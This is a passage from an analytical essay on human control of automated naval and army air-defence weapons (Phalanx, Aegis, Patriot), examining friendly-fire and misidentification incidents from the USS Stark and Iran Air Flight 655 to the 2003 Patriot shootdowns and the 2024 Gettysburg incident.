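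The missiles were in the air for about two minutes, and for part of that time they were below the *Stark*'s horizon. A lookout saw a light when the first one was launched, but took it for a ship. By the time he shouted that a missile was coming, only seconds remained. But the crew had known about the aircraft for an hour. It had flown straight at them for two minutes before firing, and its radar had locked on to the ship some minutes before that. Someone could have switched the gun to manual or automatic during that hour, so the attack seems a weaker case for machines than the missiles' short flight suggests.

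Three days earlier, another Iraqi Mirage had approached the American destroyer *Coontz*. The crew radioed the pilot at 39 miles, turned the ship broadside, put an anti-aircraft missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship. The crew had to decide while the aircraft was most likely harmless, and they chose steps they could undo. Putting Phalanx in manual mode would have been another such step, whereas automatic mode can be undone only until the gun fires.

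### The *Missouri*, 1991: rounds in a friendly ship

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate *Jarrett* two to three miles away. The *Missouri* launched chaff, metal-coated strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired through it into the battleship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* estimates that four rounds struck. One went through thin plating and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

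Accounts differ on whether there was a missile. The Defense Department places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* separates the burst from the attack. It puts the attack just before five in the morning, when the *Jarrett*'s gun was out of range and the *Missouri*'s four Phalanxes, switched to automatic, did not fire. That afternoon, the crew of another British destroyer, the *Exeter*, saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a missile. There was none, but the *Missouri* launched chaff and the *Jarrett*'s gun fired. The second account is more detailed and seems more likely, since it explains why the ships were in different positions.

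The Defense Department says the gun "malfunctioned". Chaff drifts at roughly the speed of the wind, so a test for fast objects heading for the ship should have excluded it. Neither account explains why the test did not. The radar may have measured the wrong speed or confused one echo with another.

If the later timing is correct, the incident began with a human mistake. Officers believed a missile was coming and took reasonable precautions on two ships, which together caused an engagement that none of them had ordered. Blocking the gun from firing towards the *Missouri* would have prevented the hits, but it would also have left a gap in the defence against missiles from that side, perhaps the worst place for a gap when a frigate is helping to protect a battleship.

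### The *Yugiri*, 1996: approval for the wrong target

On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a gunnery target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri*. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target behind it and shot it down. Both crew members survived without serious injuries, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

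The gun was in manual mode during this accident, although people often cite it as an example of an automatic weapon out of control. Watts and Bode quote a review board's finding that the gunnery officer ordered fire before the A-6 had left the area in which Phalanx could engage it. So there was a human in the loop, and since no enemy was attacking, the officer could have waited as long as he liked.

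The officer presumably meant to approve an attack on the towed target, but his approval applied to whatever the radar was following. The aircraft was larger than the target, flew ahead of it on the same course, and was in range. An approval controls a weapon only if the person giving it can confirm which object the machine has selected. The early Phalanx had no camera, so an operator had to rely mostly on the radar data and what he could see by looking out over the sea. Block 1B's camera would have helped, at least in clear weather.

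### The *Gravely*, 2024: a missile one mile away

Phalanx also seems to have worked as designed in combat. On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer *Gravely* had shot it down, but did not name the weapon. Officials then told reporters that the destroyer had used Phalanx, and that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship.

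*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 km/h for one Houthi cruise missile of this kind. At that speed, a missile one mile away is just over 5 seconds from impact. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, which leaves about 42 seconds or more at the same speed. The close call was the first time in the campaign that a ship had needed the gun.

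An official would not say why the *Gravely*'s longer-ranged weapons had not stopped the missile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*. None of these reports specifies whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. If it was in automatic, the crew made its decision before the missile came within the gun's range, possibly hours before, whereas in manual an operator gave the order with very little time left. The interception shows that the gun can stop a cruise missile at that distance, but not how often it would.

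### The decision to switch to automatic

A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic decides in advance to shoot at anything that moves in a certain way within a few kilometres of the ship, until someone switches it back. The captain exercises control beforehand, as Air Marshal Hill did in 1944 with his order that kept fighters above the gun belt. But the decision covers a category of objects, and the captain has not judged the particular object that the gun will shoot at.

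The operator's remaining control is the veto. By Watts and Bode's figures, the tracking radar locks on at 5 miles and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. A missile covers the distance between those points in 16 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in 6 seconds at 800. That gives the operator time to press hold-fire but hardly any time to find out anything new. A slow aircraft at 150 metres per second takes 32 seconds, which might be long enough to raise it on the radio. The veto is therefore most useful for slow aircraft, which are also more likely to be harmless, and nearly useless for the missiles the Navy bought the gun to stop. This is better than the reverse, but it offers little protection to the crew of a friendly jet, and none if the operator has left the room, as on the *Stark*. Once the gun has started, it fires about 19 rounds in the quarter of a second an operator takes to react.

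Bode and Watts would probably not call this meaningful control, since the operator can abort but has no time to question the machine's choice. This is a fair description of the last few seconds but a weaker argument against the gun, because requiring human approval for each shot would leave the ship with no defence against a missile it detects late. The United States accepts automatic fire here and exempts supervised defences of this kind from the special approval that other autonomous weapons need.

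Which mistake is worse depends on where the ship is. In these cases, leaving the gun off may have contributed to 37 deaths, while leaving it on put a few holes and dents in a battleship. That comparison is a poor basis for policy, because the *Jarrett*'s rounds could have hit a sailor and an automatic gun could hit an aircraft full of people. Automatic mode is easy to justify in a war zone with few friendly aircraft. In the Gulf in 1987 the choice was much less clear, and it was probably better to stay in manual with an operator at the console and change modes when the Mirage turned.

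Supporters of AI-controlled defences now cite Phalanx as a precedent. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* points out that the gun has long fired without human permission, and adds that a ship in open water is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by shooting at a boat racing towards it. A boat is a poor example, because boats are among the targets for which the Navy keeps a person in the loop. The point about open water is sounder, but it limits the precedent to places where the crew can be confident that almost anything fast, low and approaching is an attack.

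## Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis, which the US Navy first sent to sea in 1983, protects a group of ships and fires missiles at aircraft tens of kilometres away. Its crews often have minutes to decide whether to fire, while operators of Phalanx, which protects one ship over the last few kilometres, have seconds. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* had about seven minutes to identify an aircraft approaching from the Iranian coast. They mistook the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

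### Radar, rules and missiles

The main Aegis radar steers its beams electronically instead of turning a dish. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), it can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. It sends its tracks to "command and decision" computers, which hold each contact's position, speed, height and identity. Other computers work out when a missile could reach a target, and the ship's fire-control radars illuminate the target so that the missile can home on the reflection.

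To help identify an aircraft, the ship sends it a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Sailors call this IFF, for "identification friend or foe". Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, but both military and civil aircraft reply in Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not prove that an aircraft is harmless.

The crew controls the computers with "doctrine statements", which the Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes as automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. An invented example is a rule that alerts the crew if an object within 40 km approaches at more than 300 metres per second and gives no friendly reply. If the automatic action were instead to fire at the object, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop.

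The table follows the comparison by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks the object | Labels it, decides and fires |
| IFF doctrine | Questions transponders in a chosen area | Judges the replies |
| Identification doctrine | Labels tracks as friend, unknown or hostile | Checks the label, decides and fires |
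| Drop-track doctrine | Removes tracks that look like clutter | Notices if a real contact disappears |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Decides and fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet the set conditions | Can halt the engagement |

The crew can combine the identification rules so that a ship can label contacts automatically while its officers make every decision to fire. On newer ships, a key-operated switch can also disable the missile launchers. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) writes that standard peacetime practice is to require an operator's permission before Aegis fires.

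### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

After the Iraqi attack on the *Stark* in 1987, the Navy told its captains in the Persian Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the air force, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from the cruiser *Vincennes*. At 10:13 the *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on the boats.

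Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructs what happened next from testimony and the ship's data tapes. The times below are in Iranian local time.

| Time | Distance and height on the tapes | Aboard the *Vincennes* |
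|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 87 km, just after take-off | The radar picks up the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 81 km, 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 74 km, 4,000 ft | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 10:20 | 63 km, 6,160 ft | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14. One of the ship's guns jams |
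| 10:21 | 54 km, 7,000 ft | The ship tells the regional commander it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away. He agrees, but orders a warning first |
| 10:22 | 37 km, 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 30 km, 11,230 ft | An operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending. The captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 19 km, 12,950 ft | The captain has turned the firing key, and two missiles leave the ship. They hit at 13,500 ft, 15 km away |

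The aircraft had stayed in its air corridor, climbed continuously and answered with the same civil code throughout.

Fogarty attributed the military code to a setting on the identification supervisor's console. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his console accepted IFF replies stayed over the airport, because he had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could therefore have supplied the Mode II reply, and the damp air over the Gulf that day could have carried the signal much further than usual. The main Aegis computers never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner, but the supervisor reported the code from his console's own readout to everybody listening.

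Speed also did little to distinguish the airliner from an F-14. According to Fogarty's figures, an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. The airliner was flying at about 380.

The warnings had little chance of reaching the airliner's pilot. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, counted seven on the military distress frequency, while Fogarty counted five. ICAO found that the airliner had no radio for that frequency (UPI, 1988). The ships sent four more warnings on the civil distress frequency, which the airline had told its pilots to monitor, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to it.

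Even a pilot who heard the calls might not have known they were for him. They addressed an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14", and gave a course and speed. The only call that identified Flight 655 by its transponder code came from another frigate, the *Sides*. The Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says* puts that call 40 seconds before the missiles hit, though the distances Fogarty gives suggest slightly more than a minute. Fogarty wanted later warnings to include the code, but General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the wording already in force was adequate.

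### A person turned the key

The *Vincennes* had a human in the loop, and several crew members had to act before the missiles could leave the launcher, although people often cite the case as an example of a machine that fired by itself. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the key. A missile operator also asked for spoken confirmation of the order before pressing a button marked "firing authorize". The ship's working Phalanx was in automatic mode, but its hold-fire control was on.

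The section on combat systems doctrine is blank in the public copy of the report, so that copy does not show whether any rules were labelling or ranking contacts automatically. But the steps before the launch rule out Auto-Special for this engagement.

Rogers decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was close and he could no longer delay. Rogers had already delayed once, while the aircraft closed from 37 km to 19 km. At the airliner's speed, that gave him another minute and a half, but it also put the ship within the range at which an Iranian aircraft could have launched a Maverick missile.

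Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that a crew can err by giving too little weight to a machine. They contrast the Navy's preference for human decisions with the US Army's reliance on automatic operation in its Patriot missile system. They are right about the climb, because the computers had the correct height and the crew reported the wrong one. But the Navy's documents contradict their claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Fogarty report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

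Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data. But automatic fire would not necessarily have saved the airliner. A rule that checked whether the aircraft was climbing might have spared it, but a rule to fire at any aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within 20 km would have led to the same result, even with accurate data.

### Why the crew saw a fighter

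Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's reports differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person unconsciously fits new data to what they have already decided is happening. After the supervisor reported an F-14, a petty officer who passed air reports to the senior officers became convinced that a fighter was attacking. He feared that the senior officers were forgetting about it during the gun battle, so he repeated his warnings at every gap in the talk on the internal circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end.

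Three other sailors supported his account of a descent, but perhaps only because they had heard it from him. Their memories are not much help, because several recalled a height of 7,800 feet around the time of the launch. According to the tapes, the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreck was falling towards the sea.

Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the petty officer read out the shrinking distance and listeners took it for altitude. Rogers later argued that the ship had confused two aircraft. A 1992 naval thesis, whose abstract appears in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, supports him. The airliner's track number was 4474 at first and changed to 4131 after a few minutes. The old number passed to an aircraft 200 km away, so anyone who then called up 4474 would have read that aircraft's altitude. The tapes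 show that one operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no second aircraft had used 4131, but that does not exclude someone using the old number. The petty officer remembered noticing the change, so the theory explains his reports poorly. It could still explain what a senior officer saw, and the tapes did not record what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles.

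The displays made all these mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of Rogers showed course and speed but not height. Officers had to read the height from a small numerical display and compare two readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The air corridor was 37 km wide, but the screen showed it as a single line. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the middle, so he found it suspicious that this one was 6 km from the centre. Fogarty recommended putting height on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

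Crist pointed out that Rogers's air-defence adviser could have seen the aircraft climbing by glancing at the readout directly in front of him. Bad displays therefore do not explain the failure to check. The adviser said he had "no reason to doubt" colleagues he considered reliable, and Rogers trusted the adviser and rarely used the readout himself. One officer did notice the climb and jumped up to say that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

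Meanwhile, Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. The jammed gun forced the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other one to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. The crew also had reason to expect an air attack during the gun battle, since Iranian fighters had taken off during an earlier naval clash in April. The gun battle seems the most important of these causes because it made the F-14 identification plausible and kept Rogers, who had the firing key, from checking it.

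Senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports of descent mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying toward the ship without answering. If Crowe is right, correct altitude data would not have changed the outcome, and the human in the loop had very little to decide.

The captain of the *Sides* had much the same data and judged the aircraft harmless. He considered how close it would pass to his ship, what an F-14 could do to a warship, the lack of any fighter radar signal, and how such flights had behaved before. Two of his crew thought it was a regular airline flight. His position was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him and nobody was shooting at his ship. But his judgment shows that a captain could look at the available evidence and not see an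 attack.

Rogers's conduct is still disputed. Fogarty found that he had acted prudently and recommended no punishment for anyone. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all put at least part of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle.

David Carlson, who commanded the *Sides*, was much harsher, writing in the Naval Institute's journal in 1989 that the shooting was the climax of a pattern of aggressiveness by Rogers. According to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran maintains that the United States acted recklessly after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on American television that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, although its radio warnings had said "international waters".

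Fogarty's own timeline gives the critics some support. The gunboats turned towards the *Vincennes* only as she approached them at high speed, and before anyone gave permission to fire, the regional commander asked Rogers to confirm that the boats were not leaving. Rogers had very little time to decide about the airliner partly because he had chosen to pursue the boats. That choice was not necessarily wrong, since they had fired on his helicopter, but the shortage of time was less accidental than the official endorsements suggest.

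The Pentagon's first public account was also wrong on several points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early statements that the aircraft was diving outside its corridor at over 500 mph with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 mph.

### A system for the open ocean beside an air route

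The Navy developed Aegis to defend fleets on the open ocean against massed attacks by aircraft and missiles, mainly Soviet ones. The long distances there give the crew time. By the horizon formula used for Phalanx, an aircraft at 10,000 metres is in view from more than 400 km, over half an hour away at Flight 655's speed. Flight 655 first appeared only 87 km away, as it took off from Bandar Abbas. Airliners are also rarer far out at sea, so an unknown aircraft flying straight at the fleet is more suspicious there than near an airport.

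Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friend from enemy were designed "primarily for the open ocean environment", and that its weapons could reach further and often react faster than its sensors could judge a target. Crowe made a similar point about geography, but he defended the decision to send an Aegis cruiser because no other American ship was as well equipped to stop Iran's Silkworm missile. He thought this missile was the gravest danger. A crew on shore could launch it within minutes, and it would arrive seconds later.

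By the time the *Vincennes* sailed, it was plainly foreseeable that Aegis would be used near civil aircraft. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf, covering at least half of its navigable water, and well over a thousand airline flights passed through each week. On 8 June another American warship, the *Halyburton*, had ordered a British Airways flight to turn and nearly caused a collision with another airliner, for which the American embassy had to apologise. Rogers and the regional commander had discussed the crowded airspace several times.

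During an exercise in the Philippines in May, the crew had practised picking out attacking aircraft among ordinary traffic near an air base. But the Navy had brought their departure forward, so they missed two exercises meant for ships bound for the Gulf.

Their recent experience may also have misled them. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so a sailor could easily assume that a challenged aircraft was military. But the departures from Bandar Abbas suggested that an aircraft leaving there was more likely to be an airliner. American ships had challenged seven F-14s in about two weeks, while ten airline flights were due to leave the airport on that Sunday alone.

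It is harder to say what someone approving Aegis in the early 1980s should have expected. Nobody could have predicted this particular battle, but a cruiser is meant to go wherever the fleet goes, and American fleets spent much of the Cold War near other countries' coasts. Airliners near the ship were an ordinary part of that use, and remained so after 1988, whether or not the law requires a weapons review to consider them. An assessment in the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* warned that this kind of engagement should not be seen as "atypical and exceptional".

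### TADMUS: research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended a study of stress among crews of modern warships, and Crist wanted the Navy to measure its effects in battle simulations. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which worked on displays and training.

In the display research, experienced officers played the captain and his main tactical adviser in simulated encounters near a coast. They worked with both the usual equipment and an experimental display that plotted each contact's height and distance over time and listed the evidence for and against a threat. With the new display, they asked fewer clarifying questions, picked out more of the important contacts early and took more defensive steps against real threats. Such a plot would have made the airliner's climb hard to miss for anyone who looked at it.

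One training experiment taught teams to notice signs of stress in each other and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams did better in simulated air defence than teams without the training. But this training does not quite fit what went wrong on the *Vincennes*, where the petty officer had volunteered information at every opportunity and the information was false. A method that fits better had crews review their teamwork after each exercise, including whether they had caught and corrected each other's errors.

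The experiments involved small numbers of officers who were in no danger. They are decent evidence that a display or a habit can help in a simulator, but weaker evidence of what a frightened crew would do in combat.

### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the *Harry S. Truman*, the aircraft carrier she was protecting in the Red Sea, but nobody died. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser mistook the jet for an incoming missile as it returned from an attack on the Houthis in Yemen, and launched two missiles. One narrowly missed a second F/A-18. Its crew felt the jet shake and saw the missile fall into the sea, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

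The ships had been in the Red Sea for only seven days. Hours earlier, the carrier had launched its first attack, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. So the crew had good reason to expect a missile, just as the crew of the *Vincennes* had reason to expect a fighter. But a carrier group knows roughly when and from where its own jets will return, while Rogers had less information about the late airliner.

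The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the causes as a rapid series of mistakes on top of a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders saw what was about to happen too late to use it.

In a statement carried by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor group cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The officer aboard the *Vincennes* who jumped up had tried something like it.

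Officials repeatedly called the shooting preventable despite the pace of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The *Gettysburg* was defending a carrier against missiles, which is close to what the Navy designed Aegis to do, so a mismatch between design and use explains much less of this shooting than of the one in 1988. The crew still had to tell a friendly aircraft from an attack, and investigators traced their failure largely to how they had trained and worked together.

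## Patriot and the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air-defence missile system. Each battery has a radar, a control van and several launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. The Patriot crews believed computer reports of missiles that did not exist, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had reported the wrong altitude even though the ship's computers had the right one.

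### How Patriot labels a track and who fires

Patriot's rule-based software classifies each radar track using its location, speed, flight path, radio emissions and any transponder reply. The track may be labelled, for example, as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself.

The label also affects which interceptor the crew uses. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, the new PAC-3, which has to hit its target directly, was for ballistic missiles, and the older PAC-2, which explodes near its target, was for other threats. Crews evidently did not follow this strictly, because the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that PAC-2s made most of the war's ballistic missile engagements.

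Patriot has separate settings for labelling tracks and for firing. Operators can label tracks themselves or let the computer do it. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and an operator approves each shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also use automatic mode only against ballistic missiles. In either mode, they can abort an interceptor in flight.

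John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began studying Patriot's operators in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recounts an engineer telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer ran the battle more or less alone. This made sense for a system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there are no friendly pilots. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among all kinds of aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

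When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step of an engagement. Hawley writes that the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it began to rely on automatic mode without enough caution.

### 23 March: the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry.

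The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when Patriot displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The criteria for this label were very broad because Patriot's programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

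The crew checked the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and the Tornado also had an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could check Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's transponder was faulty, probably because its power supply had failed, and certain power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had replied to anyone at any point in the mission. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting and that the missing Mode 1 codes made the shooting more likely. If the power supply had failed, though, the aircraft might not have replied in Mode 1 either.

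The crew had about one minute to decide. That is much longer than a Phalanx operator gets, and perhaps long enough to ask someone else. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation. It means that the battery worked alone, not that it fired by itself.)

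The crew could also have waited. The board believed that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms.

The British summary does not give the firing mode. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and an operator confirmed the wrong label. Hawley writes that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode, so the Tornado case is more likely to be one of the semi-automatic incidents.

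The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on Patriot's side, while US Central Command stressed the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, and that nobody was disciplined. The board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes because they did too little to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that had been wrongly labelled.

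### 24 March: the F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. Some accounts date the incident to 25 March, the day Central Command announced it, but Fox News quotes the command as saying it happened on Monday, 24 March.

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. It quotes Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, as saying the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one and "did the right thing". The Defense Science Board concluded that the attacker had believed the battery was an enemy system. Neither account covers how Patriot had labelled the F-16 or how long it had tracked the aircraft.

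StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. No official account supports this claim. If it is true, the battery had no human in or on the loop for a while.

Patriot radars tracked other aircraft besides the F-16. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes Lambeth's description of aircrews trying to break a Patriot's lock by dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling radar aircraft.

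Nobody was hurt when the F-16 attacked a Patriot radar because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to an official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). So if the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew who fired at it might have risked the radar more than their lives by waiting. This is only one case, and a battery without a radar cannot protect the troops behind it from ballistic missiles, but waiting was perhaps less dangerous than "self-defence" suggests.

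### 2 April: the F/A-18

A Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala as he was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, and there are two accounts of why it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official account. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile too and decided that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. The news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave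 no details.

According to Hawley, after Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before it fired again, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, Patriot reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the predicted target. The seeker found White's jet instead of a missile.

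Speed gives some support to Hawley. After the 1991 war, the United Nations limited Iraq to missiles with a range of 150 km. Ignoring air resistance and the time the motor burns, a missile that just reaches a range *R* flies for

$T = \sqrt{2R/g}$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 150 km this is about 175 seconds, and the missile comes down at roughly 1,200 metres per second. A jet flying home at perhaps 250 metres per second looks nothing like that, so a false track seems more plausible than a misread jet. The same calculation gives an upper limit for the time available, which neither account states. The crews had less than three minutes, probably much less, because the radar first had to find the supposed missile.

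The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because Patriot batteries have the same kind of radar and software and may therefore make the same error. The missile-warning officers of June 1980, by contrast, had independent sensors to check.

According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The two accounts are compatible if someone rejected the board's recommendation. Hawley thinks a reprimand would have been unfair and accuses the board of hindsight bias. He seems right, because the director could have aborted the missile only if he had realised at once that his order to get ready had made a launcher fire.

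### Rules for a heavy raid, in a sky full of friendly aircraft

In 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It was also allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no role against aircraft. This strict limit protected aircraft only while Patriot labelled them correctly. In both shootings, Patriot first mislabelled the aircraft as a target the crew was allowed to fire on.

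The Defense Science Board called Patriot's procedures and software "a poor match" for the war. They relied on largely automatic operation and on crews trusting the system, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. But Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

A system can be very accurate and still be dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. If Patriot had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, that share would have been about 0.2 per cent, with the same error rate per sortie. A test that measured only the rate per sortie would therefore not have shown the problem.

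The friendly traffic was easy to foresee. More than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq every day along planned routes, and according to UPI (2003), White's last e-mail home named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns. The Army also knew about several of the faults:

| Fault | Evidence before the war | Part in the 2003 shootings |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failed to answer in Mode 4 | Many training exercises, according to the Defense Science Board | The Tornado did not answer |
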